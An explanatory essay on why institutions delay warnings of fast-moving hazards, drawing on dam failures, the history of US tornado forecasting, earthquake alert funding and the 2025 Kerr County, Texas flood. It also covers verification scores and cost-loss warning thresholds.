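# Institutional barriers to early warning of fast-moving technological hazards

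## What a warning system consists of and where it loses time

An early-warning system is a set of people, instruments and procedures for turning a sign of danger into action before the harm arrives. The standard UN definition, *Early warning system* in the terminology of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), includes risk assessment, communication and preparedness as well as monitoring and forecasting.

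Most knowledge of warning systems comes from natural hazards. By November 2025, 119 countries had reported having a system that covers several hazards, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Early warning systems reach new heights, but critical gaps jeopardize global progress* (2025). Disaster mortality is nearly six times lower in countries with more comprehensive systems than in those with limited ones, according to UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025). Wealth probably explains some of that gap, since a country that can afford good warnings can usually also afford sound buildings and hospitals.

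### The terms

A technological hazard is a danger that arises from industrial or technical systems. *Hazard*, an entry in the same UNDRR terminology, lists dam failures, factory explosions, chemical spills and nuclear radiation as examples. The list doesn't include software, but a runaway trading program fits the definition well enough. Natural hazards can also set off technological accidents, which UNDRR's *Words into Action guideline* calls "Natech". The term would cover an earthquake that splits a chemical tank.

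A town below an old earth dam can illustrate the other terms. The technological hazard is a breach of the dam. On Monday an engineer puts the chance of water topping the dam by Wednesday at one in five. This is a forecast, a statement of how likely a harmful event is, made before it begins. On Wednesday an inspector sees a sinkhole growing in the embankment. This is detection, which means noticing that the event has begun or that its immediate precursors are present. The siren that follows is an alert, a signal that gets attention with or without an explanation. A warning is a message to particular people about what is coming, where, when and what to do. Here, it could be that the dam is failing and everyone between the river and First Street should walk up to the school now. Walking up to the school is the protective action. If the warning goes out at noon and the water arrives at 12:45,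 the lead time is 45 minutes.

People often confuse alerts with warnings. A siren is an alert, and *A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies* (Mileti and Sorensen, 2015) notes that people generally do not remember what different siren patterns mean. A town with sirens therefore still needs someone to write and send the warning.

### Four elements, and what happens when one is missing

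The UN divides an early-warning system into four elements. Knowledge of the risk means knowing in advance which hazards threaten whom, such as which streets a flood would cover and who lives there. Monitoring and forecasting means watching for the hazard and estimating its course. Communication means that an official source gets an authoritative, usable message to the people concerned. The ability to respond includes evacuation plans, practice, and somewhere to go. UNDRR adds that failure in one element, or poor coordination among them, could cause the whole system to fail.

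Suppose each of the four elements works nine times in ten, independently of the others. All four then work together about 66 times in 100 (0.9⁴). Perfect monitoring would raise that only to 73. Independence is a simplification, but the general pattern holds, and it explains why spending more on the best-funded element can improve warnings less than expected.

Each element has failed on its own in past emergencies. When Hurricane Katrina reached New Orleans in 2005, the forecasts of wind, surge and rain were accurate and had come many hours ahead. According to Basher's *Global early warning systems for natural hazards*, one thing missing was knowledge of the risk, as neither the public nor its politicians fully appreciated how inadequate the levees were. Monitoring failed at the Laurel Run and Kelly Barnes dams in the United States, which both broke in the small hours in 1977. No one was on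 site, so people downstream got no warning. On communication, UNISDR's *Living with Risk*, a UN review of disaster reduction, cites British research from 1997 which found that only about half of flood warnings reached the people they were meant for. The same review describes a failed response in Grafton, Australia, in March 2001. Officials decided to evacuate all 12,000 residents from the flood zone, but fewer than one in ten left the city during the nine hours set aside for it.

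One failure in a warning system mostly defeats the rest, though less completely than the image of a chain suggests. UNISDR also reports places where residents learned of a flood informally, well before the official warning came. People look out of the window and ring their neighbours, so a broken element rarely reduces the benefit to zero, but it does waste good work in the other elements. *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence* (Reichstein, Benson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2021 flood in Germany's Ahr valley, the weather service's forecast and warning were timely and correct, but nobody anticipated the impact and the authorities did not take adequate preventive measures.

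### How fast the hazard moves

How much a failure costs depends on how much time there was to begin with, and hazards differ here by several orders of magnitude.

Some hazards leave only seconds to respond. Basher explains that earthquake shaking travels through rock more slowly than a radio signal travels through air, so a sensor near the source can trigger the shutdown of sensitive equipment far away a few seconds before the damaging stresses arrive. A person at risk has time to get under a table. Automated trading belongs in this class too, because programs can react to one another faster than any supervisor can read a screen. Since a few seconds is too short for deliberation, the people in charge have to decide months earlier and build the decision into a machine that closes the valve or halts the market.

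A toxic release or a tornado typically leaves only minutes for warning and response. That is too short for a conference call, but one official can issue a warning in that time if she already has the authority and a prewritten message. People can go indoors and shut the windows, or get down to a cellar, but they do not have time to pack and drive away.

Dam breaches and flash floods can leave hours to act, enough for a second opinion, talks between the dam's owner and the counties downstream, and evacuation by road. But people just below the dam may have only minutes while a town far down the valley has half a day, so Mileti and Sorensen advise emergency managers to match the instructions to the time each group has left. People with enough time can drive, but those with little often have to leave on foot or move to a higher floor. The protective actions in their guide even include grabbing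 something that floats. They also recommend special messages when an hour or less remains.

A slow hazard also leaves people little time if the decision to act comes late. At Canyon Lake, in South Dakota, severe thunderstorms and flash-flood warnings preceded the dam's failure in June 1972. The hazard had built up for hours, but the decision to evacuate came at about 10:39 in the evening and the dam failed at about 10:45. That left people close below the dam about as much time as they would have before a tornado. The case study is in the US Army Corps of Engineers' *HEC-LifeSim Life Loss Estimation Technical Reference Manual* (2020), the handbook to a program that simulates deaths in floods.

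### The time budget

Whether a warning can work at all is a matter of subtraction:

**spare time = time from first adequate signal to harm − (assessment + decision + dissemination + protective action)**

Assessment is the time spent working out what the signal means. Decision is the time from that conclusion to the release of a warning, including the operator's call to whoever has the authority to issue one. Dissemination is the time the message takes to reach people, and protective action is the time they need to prepare and get out of danger. Assessment and decision together make up the issuance delay. The lead time is the time left after that delay, and people are safe if it is longer than dissemination and protective action combined.

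The US Army Corps of Engineers divides the same sequence into more steps, making the operator's call a separate step and separating the journey to safety from the preparations for it. The scheme also applies to hazards other than water. According to the Corps' *Welcome to LifeSim*, the LifeSim software can handle fires and toxic gas.

In this example with invented numbers, a flood from a dam breach will reach a town 90 minutes after the first adequate signal. Engineers need 15 minutes to assess the signal, officials need 30 to decide, the message takes 20 to spread, and residents need 45 to get out.

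| Case (minutes) | Signal to flood | Assessment | Decision | Dissemination | Protective action | Spare time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 90 | 15 | 30 | 20 | 45 | −20 |
| Decision time halved | 90 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 45 | −5 |
| Decision step removed | 90 | 15 | 0 | 20 | 45 | +10 |
| 30 more minutes of forecast | 120 | 15 | 30 | 20 | 45 | +10 |
| 30 more minutes, but officials wait for confirmation | 120 | 45 | 30 | 20 | 45 | −20 |

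The warning currently goes out 45 minutes before the water arrives, but the town needs 65 minutes. Even halving the decision time would leave the town five minutes short, while removing the decision step would give it ten minutes to spare.

Removing the decision from the emergency means making it in advance. Mileti and Sorensen recommend written triggers that the dam's operator and the emergency managers agree on beforehand. In their sample scheme, a rapidly enlarging sinkhole puts the dam at a level where a breach is very likely, and the actions listed for that level include evacuation by vehicle. An official who sees that the trigger has been met then has nothing left to decide. The drawback is that a fixed trigger will sometimes cause a town to be evacuated unnecessarily.

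Forecasting the breach 30 minutes earlier would give the town the same ten-minute safety margin as a trigger, but it would require instruments on the dam and better models of how embankments erode, which researchers are still developing. A trigger requires a one-page agreement that several organisations are willing to sign, which may turn out to be harder. The extra half hour only helps if officials treat the earlier signal as good enough to act on. If they wait to see the sinkhole for themselves, assessment takes up the whole half hour and the town is again 20 minutes short.

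This is why the word "adequate" in the formula matters. On the morning Teton Dam in Idaho failed in June 1976, observers noted slightly turbid leakage at 7:00. The decision to call the sheriff came at about 10:43, and the crest collapsed at 11:55. The available warning time was nearly five hours if measured from the leakage, but only about 72 minutes if measured from the decision to call. Slightly cloudy water is not enough to predict a collapse, and an inspector who evacuated a valley at every such sign would soon lose the job, even if the earlier time seems the right one in hindsight.

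The formula also simplifies what happens. Messages spread and households leave at varying speeds, so a spare time of minus 5 minutes means that the slower residents get caught, not that everyone does. The steps can overlap, since some people leave before any order comes. Halving the time for protective action would also have saved the imaginary town, with two and a half minutes to spare. But that step includes packing, searching for relatives and driving out, so there is a limit to how much officials can shorten it.

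### What makes a barrier institutional

A barrier to warning is institutional when rules, roles, incentives or money cause the delay, rather than physics or instruments. A workable test is to keep the dam, the river and the gauges the same and change only who may do what, who pays and who gets blamed. If the delay shrinks, it was institutional. Many delays meet this test. The US Army Corps of Engineers lists finding a phone number, completing internal reporting and getting approval to notify the emergency agency among the things that can delay the operator's call. Once notified, the agency may need its own authorization before it can issue an evacuation order.

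Oroville Dam in California shows how weak the link between the people who detect a hazard and the official who issues the warning can be. At around 2:00 in the afternoon on 12 February 2017, state geologists saw erosion cutting back toward the emergency spillway. They continued to gather information and took it to the incident command centre at around 3:00. The sheriff of Butte County learned of the danger at about 3:30, when he overheard staff there wondering aloud whether he knew. He issued an evacuation warning within the hour, and the spillway held. The US Army Corps of Engineers comments that the notice might have come later or not at all if he had not overheard them. Part of the hour and a half between the first sighting and the sheriff's learning of it was due to the geologists' uncertainty about how much erosion the ground near the spillway could take. But better gauges or models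 would not have settled whose job it was to tell the sheriff.

Nobody has measured well how much of the lost time is institutional in general. UNISDR quotes Sorensen's 2000 judgement that better local management and decision-making matter more than more advanced technology, though both would help. *Bridging gaps in research and practice for early warning systems* (2025) describes forecasting technology as well established and finds persistent gaps in governance, accountability, standard procedures and training. These are expert judgements, not the results of a controlled comparison. Bernfeld (2020) points out that researchers understand a lot about how hazards are identified and how the public responds to messages, but few have studied what officials do in between.

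The test is harder to apply when the obstacle is money. If a suitable instrument exists but the owner has not bought it, or has bought it but pays nobody to answer the alarm, the lost time counts as institutional. The Laurel Run and Kelly Barnes dams failed with nobody on site to see it. That could be classed as an instrument problem, but it is better classed as institutional because a water-level gauge with an alarm is ordinary equipment.

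## Why forecasting ability does not by itself produce a warning service

Forecasting is a scientific skill, while a warning service is an organisation with a budget, a list of people to reach and someone whose job is to reach them. Either can exist for decades without the other. In the United States, an army sergeant was forecasting tornadoes in 1884, but the government did not set up a public tornado forecasting service until 1952. Nobody can predict earthquakes, yet Mexico, Japan and the US West Coast all have services that warn people of the shaking.

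### Tornado forecasts in the United States

In the 1880s the US Army Signal Corps ran the national weather service. One of its sergeants, John P. Finley, organised more than 2,000 observers east of the Rocky Mountains to report tornadoes and the weather that came with them. He used their reports to chart the weather patterns that tended to produce tornadoes, and in 1884 and 1885 he issued 57 experimental alerts, whose accuracy researchers still dispute. After 1886 his predictions could no longer reach the public because the Corps had banned the word "tornado" from its forecasts. According to Corfidi's *The Birth and Early Years of the Storm Prediction Center* (1999), the chief signal officer thought that fear of a predicted tornado would eventually do more harm than the tornado itself.

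The Weather Bureau, the civilian agency that took over in 1890, kept the ban. Its officials also feared panic, but they had a better reason: they knew too little about the upper atmosphere to forecast for the small area that a tornado hits, and a forecast covering half a state would be wrong for nearly everyone in it. The evidence for panic was thinner. J. I. Widmeyer, who ran the Bureau's Oklahoma section, complained that residents fled to caves and cellars whenever a thunderstorm appeared, and he believed that the damp there had killed more people than all the tornadoes that had ever occurred. Corfidi mentions communities that came close to panic at rumours of tornadoes, so the fear had some basis, although people rely on rumours when there is no official forecast.

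The Bureau lifted the ban in 1938. By then balloons were sending routine readings from the upper air, and in 1943 two meteorologists, Showalter and Fulks, published a substantial study of the conditions in which tornadoes form. Yet the Bureau's district offices issued very few tornado forecasts in the 1940s, so the ban cannot have been the only obstacle. Forecasters still felt that the public did not understand what a tornado forecast was for. They were less reluctant when the audience was small and had an obvious use for the information. During the war the Bureau set up dense networks of storm spotters around munitions plants, and later around airfields and training camps, to give local warnings. The networks closed soon after the war.

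On the evening of 20 March 1948, a tornado struck Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma without warning. It injured several people and caused more than $10 million in damage, much of it to parked aircraft. The next day the commanding general, Fred Borum, told two of the base's weather officers, Major E. J. Fawbush and Captain R. C. Miller, to find out whether such storms could be forecast. The base also adopted a plan to move aircraft into hangars and tie down loose objects if the weather station forecast heavy thunderstorms.

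*The Tinker AFB Tornadoes of March 1948*, by Maddox and Crisp, reconstructs what happened five days later. On the morning of 25 March, the two officers thought the weather charts looked much like those of the 20th, and they told Borum. They issued a severe thunderstorm warning, valid from 3:00 in the afternoon. By 2:30 a line of storms was approaching, and Borum came back to the weather station to ask whether tornadoes were likely. The officers told him that the probability was high enough to justify a warning, and he said "Do it!" At 3:00 they issued the first operational tornado forecast, valid from 4:00 to 6:00. The tornado crossed the base at about 6:00, causing another $6 million of damage but no injuries.

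Miller used to say that he and Fawbush made the forecast because the two days were so similar. Maddox and Crisp redrew the charts from the original data and found the days much less alike than he remembered. The surface maps were similar, but conditions higher up were markedly different, and by modern standards 25 March was by far the more dangerous day. They conclude that Borum's presence in the weather station and the new plan probably contributed at least as much to the forecast as the similarity did. This judgement about two men's motives was made fifty years later and can't be proved, but it would explain why the forecast came from Tinker and not from the Weather Bureau, whose forecasters could read the same published studies that Fawbush and Miller used.

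Unlike the Bureau, the base had a commander who could order the warning, a defined audience, and an action that the audience had already agreed to take. These also made a false alarm less serious, since at Tinker it would have meant an afternoon of pushing aircraft in and out of hangars. A false alarm from the Bureau would have reached people across several states, most of whom had no plan, and the newspapers would have heard about it. Even at Tinker, the two officers felt they were risking their jobs. They were also very lucky, since a base can easily go a century without a tornado, and their forecast would have counted as a failure if the second tornado had missed.

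The Air Force then built a service for itself. From February 1951, a centre at Tinker issued tornado advisories to all Air Force sites on the US mainland, and many of these forecasts also reached the public. They stopped reaching the public in March 1952, after tornadoes struck Alabama, Arkansas and Georgia and word leaked out that the Air Force had warned bases in the region but not the people living around them. The Air Force then forbade its staff to release the forecasts, which made people more curious about them.

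In July 1950 Francis Reichelderfer, chief of the Weather Bureau, told field offices to stop telling reporters that they were not permitted to issue tornado forecasts, but added that any such forecast should have a good probability of coming true. In March 1952, under pressure from the public and Congress, he set up a tornado forecasting unit. It issued its first public bulletin on 17 March, and no tornado occurred in the area it covered. The next day, Reichelderfer remarked that the public would not find this type of forecast very acceptable in the long run.

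The unit did much better on 21 March. Its bulletin went out at 1:00 p.m., and the first tornado touched down in Arkansas two and a half hours later. More than two dozen followed by the next morning. The forecasters missed the danger in north-east Arkansas but predicted most of the rest. Even so, 204 people died. Corfidi attributes the toll at least partly to poor communications and disaster plans. The bulletin had gone by teletype to district offices, which telephoned local offices and the media, and the response then depended on each town. The Bureau finally had a forecast as good as Tinker's, but the towns had no equivalent of Borum's plan.

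Once tornado forecasts began to succeed, the Bureau worried less about public panic and more that people would ignore forecasts after a few false alarms. By the late 1950s, successful forecasts and extensive public education had largely resolved these concerns. The central unit did not get full authority over public tornado forecasts until 1958. Before then, if a forecast affected only one district, that district's office decided whether to mention tornadoes.

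Organisation affected the quality of the forecasts too. In 1953 the Bureau's Kansas City office had one man, D. S. Foster, who worked only on severe weather. The office failed to forecast 23% of severe-weather days when he was on duty and 82% when he was off and the regular staff did the job. The percentages are rough, since they come from one forecaster in one season. But the office had the same instruments whether or not he was working, so some of the missed forecasts were due to staffing rather than the limits of the science.

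### Earthquake early warning

An earthquake early-warning system does not need a forecast, because it detects an earthquake that has already begun and sends a signal that travels faster than the shaking. In 1868, after a destructive earthquake on the Hayward Fault, a San Francisco newspaper published J. D. Cooper's proposal to place detectors some distance from the city and connect them by telegraph to a bell. Electronics later made this practical, but California did not have a statewide public service until 2019.

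Mexico and Japan both built theirs after a catastrophe.

| Place | Preceding disaster | First general public alerts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico City | 1985 earthquake, thousands dead | 1993 | 8 years |
| Japan | 1995 Kobe earthquake, more than 6,000 dead | 2007 | 12 years |
| US West Coast | None on this scale | 2019 in California, 2021 in Oregon and Washington | n/a |

The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California killed 63 people and brought down an elevated freeway in Oakland. The US Geological Survey, the federal agency responsible for earthquake monitoring, quickly put together a temporary system to warn the crews in the wreckage about aftershocks. The situation closely resembled Tinker, since the crews were few, easy to reach by radio, and knew to get out from under the concrete. But nobody turned the temporary system into a permanent one for the public.

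ShakeAlert, the current earthquake warning system on the West Coast, grew out of research by the Geological Survey and several universities, and it began sending test alerts to selected users in 2012. Much of the funding was then private, including about $6 million that the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation had given to three universities. Congress made its first dedicated appropriation, $5 million, for the 2015 budget year, a few months after a moderate earthquake damaged Napa. The Geological Survey's 2014 plan estimated that a full system would cost about $38 million to build and $16 million a year to run, so the first appropriation was less than four months of operating costs. In 2017 the Trump administration proposed ending the federal funding, but Congress raised it to about $23 million for 2018, and California contributed money of its own. Public alerts began in 2019.

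Three cases are too few to show that a system needs a disaster before anyone will pay for it, and geography explains part of the difference. Mexico City's system was built for earthquakes that start near the Pacific coast, hundreds of kilometres away, so the city can get a minute or more of warning. Many Californian faults run close to or under the cities, where the warning may be a few seconds or nothing, and faster alerts tend to be less accurate. Californian legislators were therefore being asked to fund a less useful system. Still, the cost was small for a region with tens of millions of people, and it took years to secure the money even though a prototype was already working.

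### Who pays, and who gets the credit

The cost of a warning system falls on one budget in the current year, and the officials who approve it have to answer for it. The benefits are spread over everyone who might be near a monitored river or fault in the next thirty years, most of whom will never know that they benefited. Taxpayers who object to the cost therefore have a reason to attend budget meetings, while most of the people the system would save don't know that they have a stake in the decision.

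Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested how American voters respond to federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. For almost every county and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, they collected data on natural disaster damage and both kinds of spending in the three years before the vote. They then estimated whether the president's party did better in a county when either kind of spending rose there. Comparing each county with itself over time removes lasting differences between counties, such as exposure to hurricanes. Allowing for each election year separately removes national swings, such as those caused by a recession.

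Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's vote share in the county by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, and imprecision alone doesn't explain this, because the standard error puts even the top of the 95% range at only about 15% of the estimate for relief. Federal spending followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

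Neglecting preparedness would be harmless if it were poor value, so Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much it saves. A 1% rise in preparedness spending was associated with a fall of about 0.105% in later damage. Damage in the three years before each of the 1996, 2000 and 2004 elections averaged $47 billion, while preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles averaged $670 million, so each dollar spent saved about $7.37 within a single cycle. Including savings in later cycles, after deductions for interest and wear, brings the total to about $15. This became the famous figure, but it should be treated with some caution. Given the standard error, the one-cycle saving could be anywhere between about $1.60 and $13. The $15 is also an average, and if governments fund the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will save less than the last.

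It is less clear why voters behave like this. Healy and Malhotra found that spending in the final year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years, and that larger preparedness projects did no better than small ones. They also found that relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost a crop, and not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to build a warning siren, which is a shared good. But only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness that they received personally.

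Applying the study to warning systems requires extrapolation, because Healy and Malhotra's preparedness category included flood control, beach erosion works and firefighter training, and their main results concern federal money and presidents rather than a county's decision about river gauges. They also found a partial exception. In the late 1990s, a well-publicised federal scheme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for local preparedness. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats, who held the presidency, gained 1.9 points more in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that other differences between the counties could explain this, but it suggests that voters may reward preparedness they can see.

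Public attention to preparedness fades after a disaster. Late in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called flood protection their top concern. The questions differed, so the true drop was probably smaller, but it was surely large. Living through a disaster may also matter less than understanding the benefits of preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study in the journal *Political Behavior* whose findings suggest that opposition to such spending comes from missing information and misconceptions, not lack of experience.

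### Kerr County, Texas

Kerr County, Texas, lies along the upper Guadalupe River in an area known as Flash Flood Alley. It has about 54,000 residents and many summer camps. In 1987 a flood killed ten teenagers who were being evacuated from a camp by bus. By 2016 the county's commissioners knew that neighbouring counties had better warning systems, some with sirens. Kerr County had flashing lights at river crossings and phone alerts that residents could sign up for, but reception was poor near the headwaters. The Texas Tribune (2025) reviewed transcripts of the commissioners' meetings and found that they had discussed flood warning nearly two dozen times since 2016.

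Kerr County first sought federal money, which the state distributes. In 2017 it applied for $731,413 towards a $976,000 flood warning system. The state refused because the county had no current hazard mitigation plan, which such grants require. The county applied again in 2018 for a system costing just over $925,000, of which it would have paid about $231,000, according to Axios' *Why Kerr County lost bid for flood warning funds* (2025). This time the state gave priority to counties that Hurricane Harvey had damaged. Favoring counties that have recently had a disaster may be fair to the victims, but it is a poor way to fund prevention.

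In 2021 the county received $10.2 million in federal pandemic relief, about ten times the price of the warning system, and could have spent it on flood protection. Some residents wanted to return the money on political grounds. In a county survey, 42% of the 180 respondents agreed, though so few replies are weak evidence of opinion across the county. The commissioners kept the money and spent $7 million on a radio system for the sheriff and fire services, which is also useful in an emergency. The Tribune could not establish whether they knew they could have used the money for flood warnings. By 2024 a county document listed both the warning system and the sirens as "deferred", according to a Scripps News report carried by the television station LEX 18.

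The last chance to fund a warning system before the flood came when the Upper Guadalupe River Authority, the local water agency, asked a state fund to help pay for a $1 million system. The fund offered a grant of $50,000, or 5%, and an interest-free loan for the rest. It gave its largest grants to places with the lowest incomes, and Kerr County's income was too high to qualify for one. The authority declined the offer. State legislators later called this "pathetic" and "disturbing", but ProPublica and the Tribune found that at least 90 other local governments had turned down money from the same fund, many of them because the grants were so small.

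Repaying the $950,000 loan over thirty years would have cost about $32,000 a year, or 60 cents per resident, before the cost of running the system. Officials said they were not sure that the authority could repay it, and a default could have brought state sanctions. Still, the county could probably have afforded 60 cents per resident. The more likely obstacle was that the cost would appear in a local budget watched by people who wanted lower taxes, while much of the benefit would go to children at summer camps whose parents voted elsewhere.

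On the afternoon of 3 July 2025, the National Weather Service issued a flood watch for an area that included Kerr County, Texas. At 1:14 the next morning it issued a flash flood warning for part of the county, and at 4:03 it declared a flash flood emergency, its most serious category. The Guadalupe River rose more than 30 feet in five hours, according to PreventionWeb. The flood killed 119 people, including 25 girls and two counsellors at Camp Mystic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Flood warning siren testing underway along Guadalupe River in Kerr County* (2026). Forecasters had not foreseen the exact height of the water, but they had issued official warnings hours before dawn. Raymond Howard, a council member in the town of Ingram, ignored the first two alerts on his phone before he realised what was happening and knocked on his neighbours' doors.

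The system that the county failed to buy might not have saved those people, although the anger afterwards implied that it would have. The 2018 version would have detected high water at ten low crossings, where roads dip through the river, and sent the readings to a radio tower so that local agencies could put them on a website. That would have helped drivers, but the flood came in the middle of the night, and a website would not have woken children asleep in cabins. Earlier plans had mentioned sirens, but the county dropped them after objections, including one commissioner's worry that they would go off in the middle of the night, according to Michigan Public (2025).

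Within months of the flood, the Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 3, which set aside $50 million for sirens and related equipment in 30 flood-prone counties. Kerr County had to apply for funding like the others, but the river authority paid for the first sirens from its own reserves and then claimed the money back from the state, as FOX 7 Austin's *Kerr County installs first flash flood warning sirens under Senate Bill 3* describes. Six sirens passed their tests on 15 May 2026. The eight installed by the flood's first anniversary had cost $716,000, according to CBS News' *A year after catastrophic floods, Texas expands warning sirens*. The river authority had earlier hesitated over a $950,000 loan, but after the flood it found most of that sum within a year, helped by the state's promise to pay.

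Healy and Malhotra's account fits what happened after the flood better than what happened before it. The rush of state money after the flood resembles the burst of interest after Katrina. But the commissioners had shown interest in preparedness for years before the flood by repeatedly applying for grants. State rules about plans, priorities or income, written for other reasons, often stopped them. Voters' dislike of taxes mattered because these rules left the county to pay. If the county had received the grant it asked for, covering three quarters of the cost, it would probably have had some kind of system by 2020.

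Sirens also need a procedure for using them, and Kerr County installed its new ones before finishing that procedure. In late June 2026 Shorey Harmon, the county's head of emergency management and the only employee listed on its website, told a public meeting that he could activate the sirens and would decide when to do so from Weather Service reports and gauge readings. But he described the exact protocol and the county's updated emergency plan as a "work in progress", according to Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (2026). Nine gauges measured the level of the Guadalupe across the county, but there was only one on each of the two forks where the camps are, which together run for more than 40 miles. Each siren carries about a mile in good conditions, and one riverside property owner told CBS News that nobody would have heard them in a storm like the one in 2025.

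ABC News' *Texas Hill Country floods test new warning systems* (2026) reports that the Hill Country was flooding again by mid-July 2026. Weeks earlier, county officials had not answered reporters who asked what rainfall or river level would set off the sirens.

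## How much evidence should trigger a warning

A warning threshold is the amount of evidence, or the probability of harm, at which an official should issue a warning. One example is the rainfall or river level that should set off Kerr County's sirens. A low threshold leads to false alarms, which are warnings with no harmful event afterward. A high threshold leads to misses, which are harmful events without a warning. Better gauges can reduce both, but an official deciding whether to issue a warning has only the gauges already in the river, so she can reduce false alarms only by accepting more misses.

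### Finley's table

Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts are still the standard example of this trade-off. From March to May 1884, he judged twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts were favourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. An alarm counted as correct if a funnel cloud appeared in the district during that time. Murphy (1996) pooled the monthly figures into one table in *The Finley Affair*.

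| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley published the percentage of his forecasts that were correct, which comes to 96.6% (2,708 of 2,803) over the whole trial. Two months after his paper appeared, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

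The comparison unfairly makes Finley look worse than useless. Never forecasting a tornado would have removed his 72 false alarms and added 28 misses. The percentage of correct forecasts rises because 72 is more than 28, but this supports never warning only if a missed tornado is no worse than a false alarm. The percentage also counts as successes thousands of calm afternoons that anyone could have forecast. Gilbert complained that Finley had treated the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle called Finley's figure "a striking and, perhaps, much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations".

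Three common measures avoid the problem by leaving out the correct negatives:

- Probability of detection is the share of events that had a warning: hits / (hits + misses). Finley's was 28/51, or 55%.
- False alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no event followed: false alarms / (hits + false alarms). His was 72/100, or 72%.
- Threat score is hits / (hits + misses + false alarms). His was 28/123, or 0.23. Gilbert proposed it in his reply to Finley.

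A forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero on both probability of detection and threat score. Issuing 100 alarms at random would have produced about 1.8 hits on average, so Finley had roughly fifteen times as many hits as expected by chance.

Modern American tornado warnings score about the same as Finley's forecasts. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about seven in ten confirmed tornadoes have a warning and about three in four warnings are false alarms, which gives a threat score of about 0.23. Forecasters have still made progress since 1884, because they now achieve that score for much smaller areas. Finley's 18 districts divided up the central and eastern United States, while an average tornado warning now covers 272 square miles. A false alarm ratio therefore means little without the size of the area and the length of time that the warning covers.

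### The cost-loss rule

Whether a 28% success rate is good enough depends on what people do with the forecast. Murphy credits the philosopher C. S. Peirce with what may be the first mathematical treatment of this question, an 1884 formula for the average profit per prediction.

The simplest version needs three quantities. Acting on a warning costs C, whether or not the event comes. If the event does come, acting avoids a loss of L. The probability of the event is p. Someone who acts pays C, while someone who does nothing loses pL on average. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when C is less than pL, which gives the rule:

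**warn when p > C / L**

Suppose evacuating the town below the dam would cost $200,000 in lost work and fuel, and would avoid $5 million of harm if the dam broke. The threshold is then 4%. Monday's forecast of a one in five chance that water would top the dam is far above that. At exactly 4%, officials would order an average of 24 needless evacuations for every necessary one and still break even. L includes only the harm that evacuation would avoid, so it excludes damage to the houses, which would flood either way. The rule is based on averages, which suits a government that makes many such decisions. A family that could lose everything in one night may reasonably act at a lower probability.

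For someone who would suffer from a tornado anywhere in the district, Finley's alarms were worth acting on if precautions cost less than 28% of the loss they avoided. When he forecast no tornado, one still occurred 0.85% of the time (23 in 2,703). His forecasts were therefore useful to people whose ratio of cost to loss lay between 0.85% and 28%. People with a lower ratio should have taken precautions every day regardless of the forecast, and those with a higher ratio should never have taken them.

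A tornado hurts only people in its path, so few people in a district under an alarm were likely to be hurt. If a typical tornado damaged one ten-thousandth of a district, a particular farmhouse had about one chance in 36,000 of being hit after an alarm. That risk would justify looking at the sky now and then, but hardly eight hours in a cellar.

The 28% is also an average over all the alarms. Finley was right in 6 of 43 alarms in March and 11 of 25 in April, so some alarms rested on much better evidence than others. The rule applies to each alarm separately, and many alarms can be not worth issuing even when the average is good.

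No single threshold suits everyone, because sheltering disrupts some people more than others. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, a study of warnings from 1996 to 2004, estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings, worth $2.7 billion. Taking shelter is much harder for a surgeon halfway through an operation than for someone watching television in a house with a basement.

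Ugarov (2023), in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, asked more than 1,000 Americans what they would do at home if they learned the probability of a tornado within ten miles. In the internet survey, 59% would take some protective action at a probability of 10%. In the mail survey, 60% would do so at 20%, the lowest probability listed. An ordinary warning implies a probability of about 35%, so most respondents would want some notice at a lower probability. However, the scenario was hypothetical, and "protective action" included looking for more information. Ugarov estimates that adding probabilities to warnings would be worth $76–139 million a year because people could choose their own thresholds for acting.

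### What the official stands to lose

The official who issues the warning bears none of C or L, or only a small part of them. She mostly risks blame, F for a false alarm and M for a miss. Her expected blame is (1 − p)F if she warns and pM if she stays silent. If she considers only herself, she will warn when p is greater than F / (F + M).

Society's threshold has the same form. In the dam example, a false alarm costs $200,000 and a miss costs an extra $4.8 million, which is the $5 million of harm minus the $200,000 saved by not evacuating, so the threshold is again 4%. But an official who expects equal blame for both errors has a threshold of 50% and would not evacuate the town on Monday. If she expects four times as much blame for a needless evacuation as for a flood that everyone regards as an act of God, her threshold is 80%. Even if the engineers halved the uncertainty in their forecast,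 she still might not act. Legal penalties can raise or lower this threshold.

This helps explain why General Borum's order mattered at Tinker. It took some of the blame for a false alarm off his two forecasters, though it gave them no new evidence.

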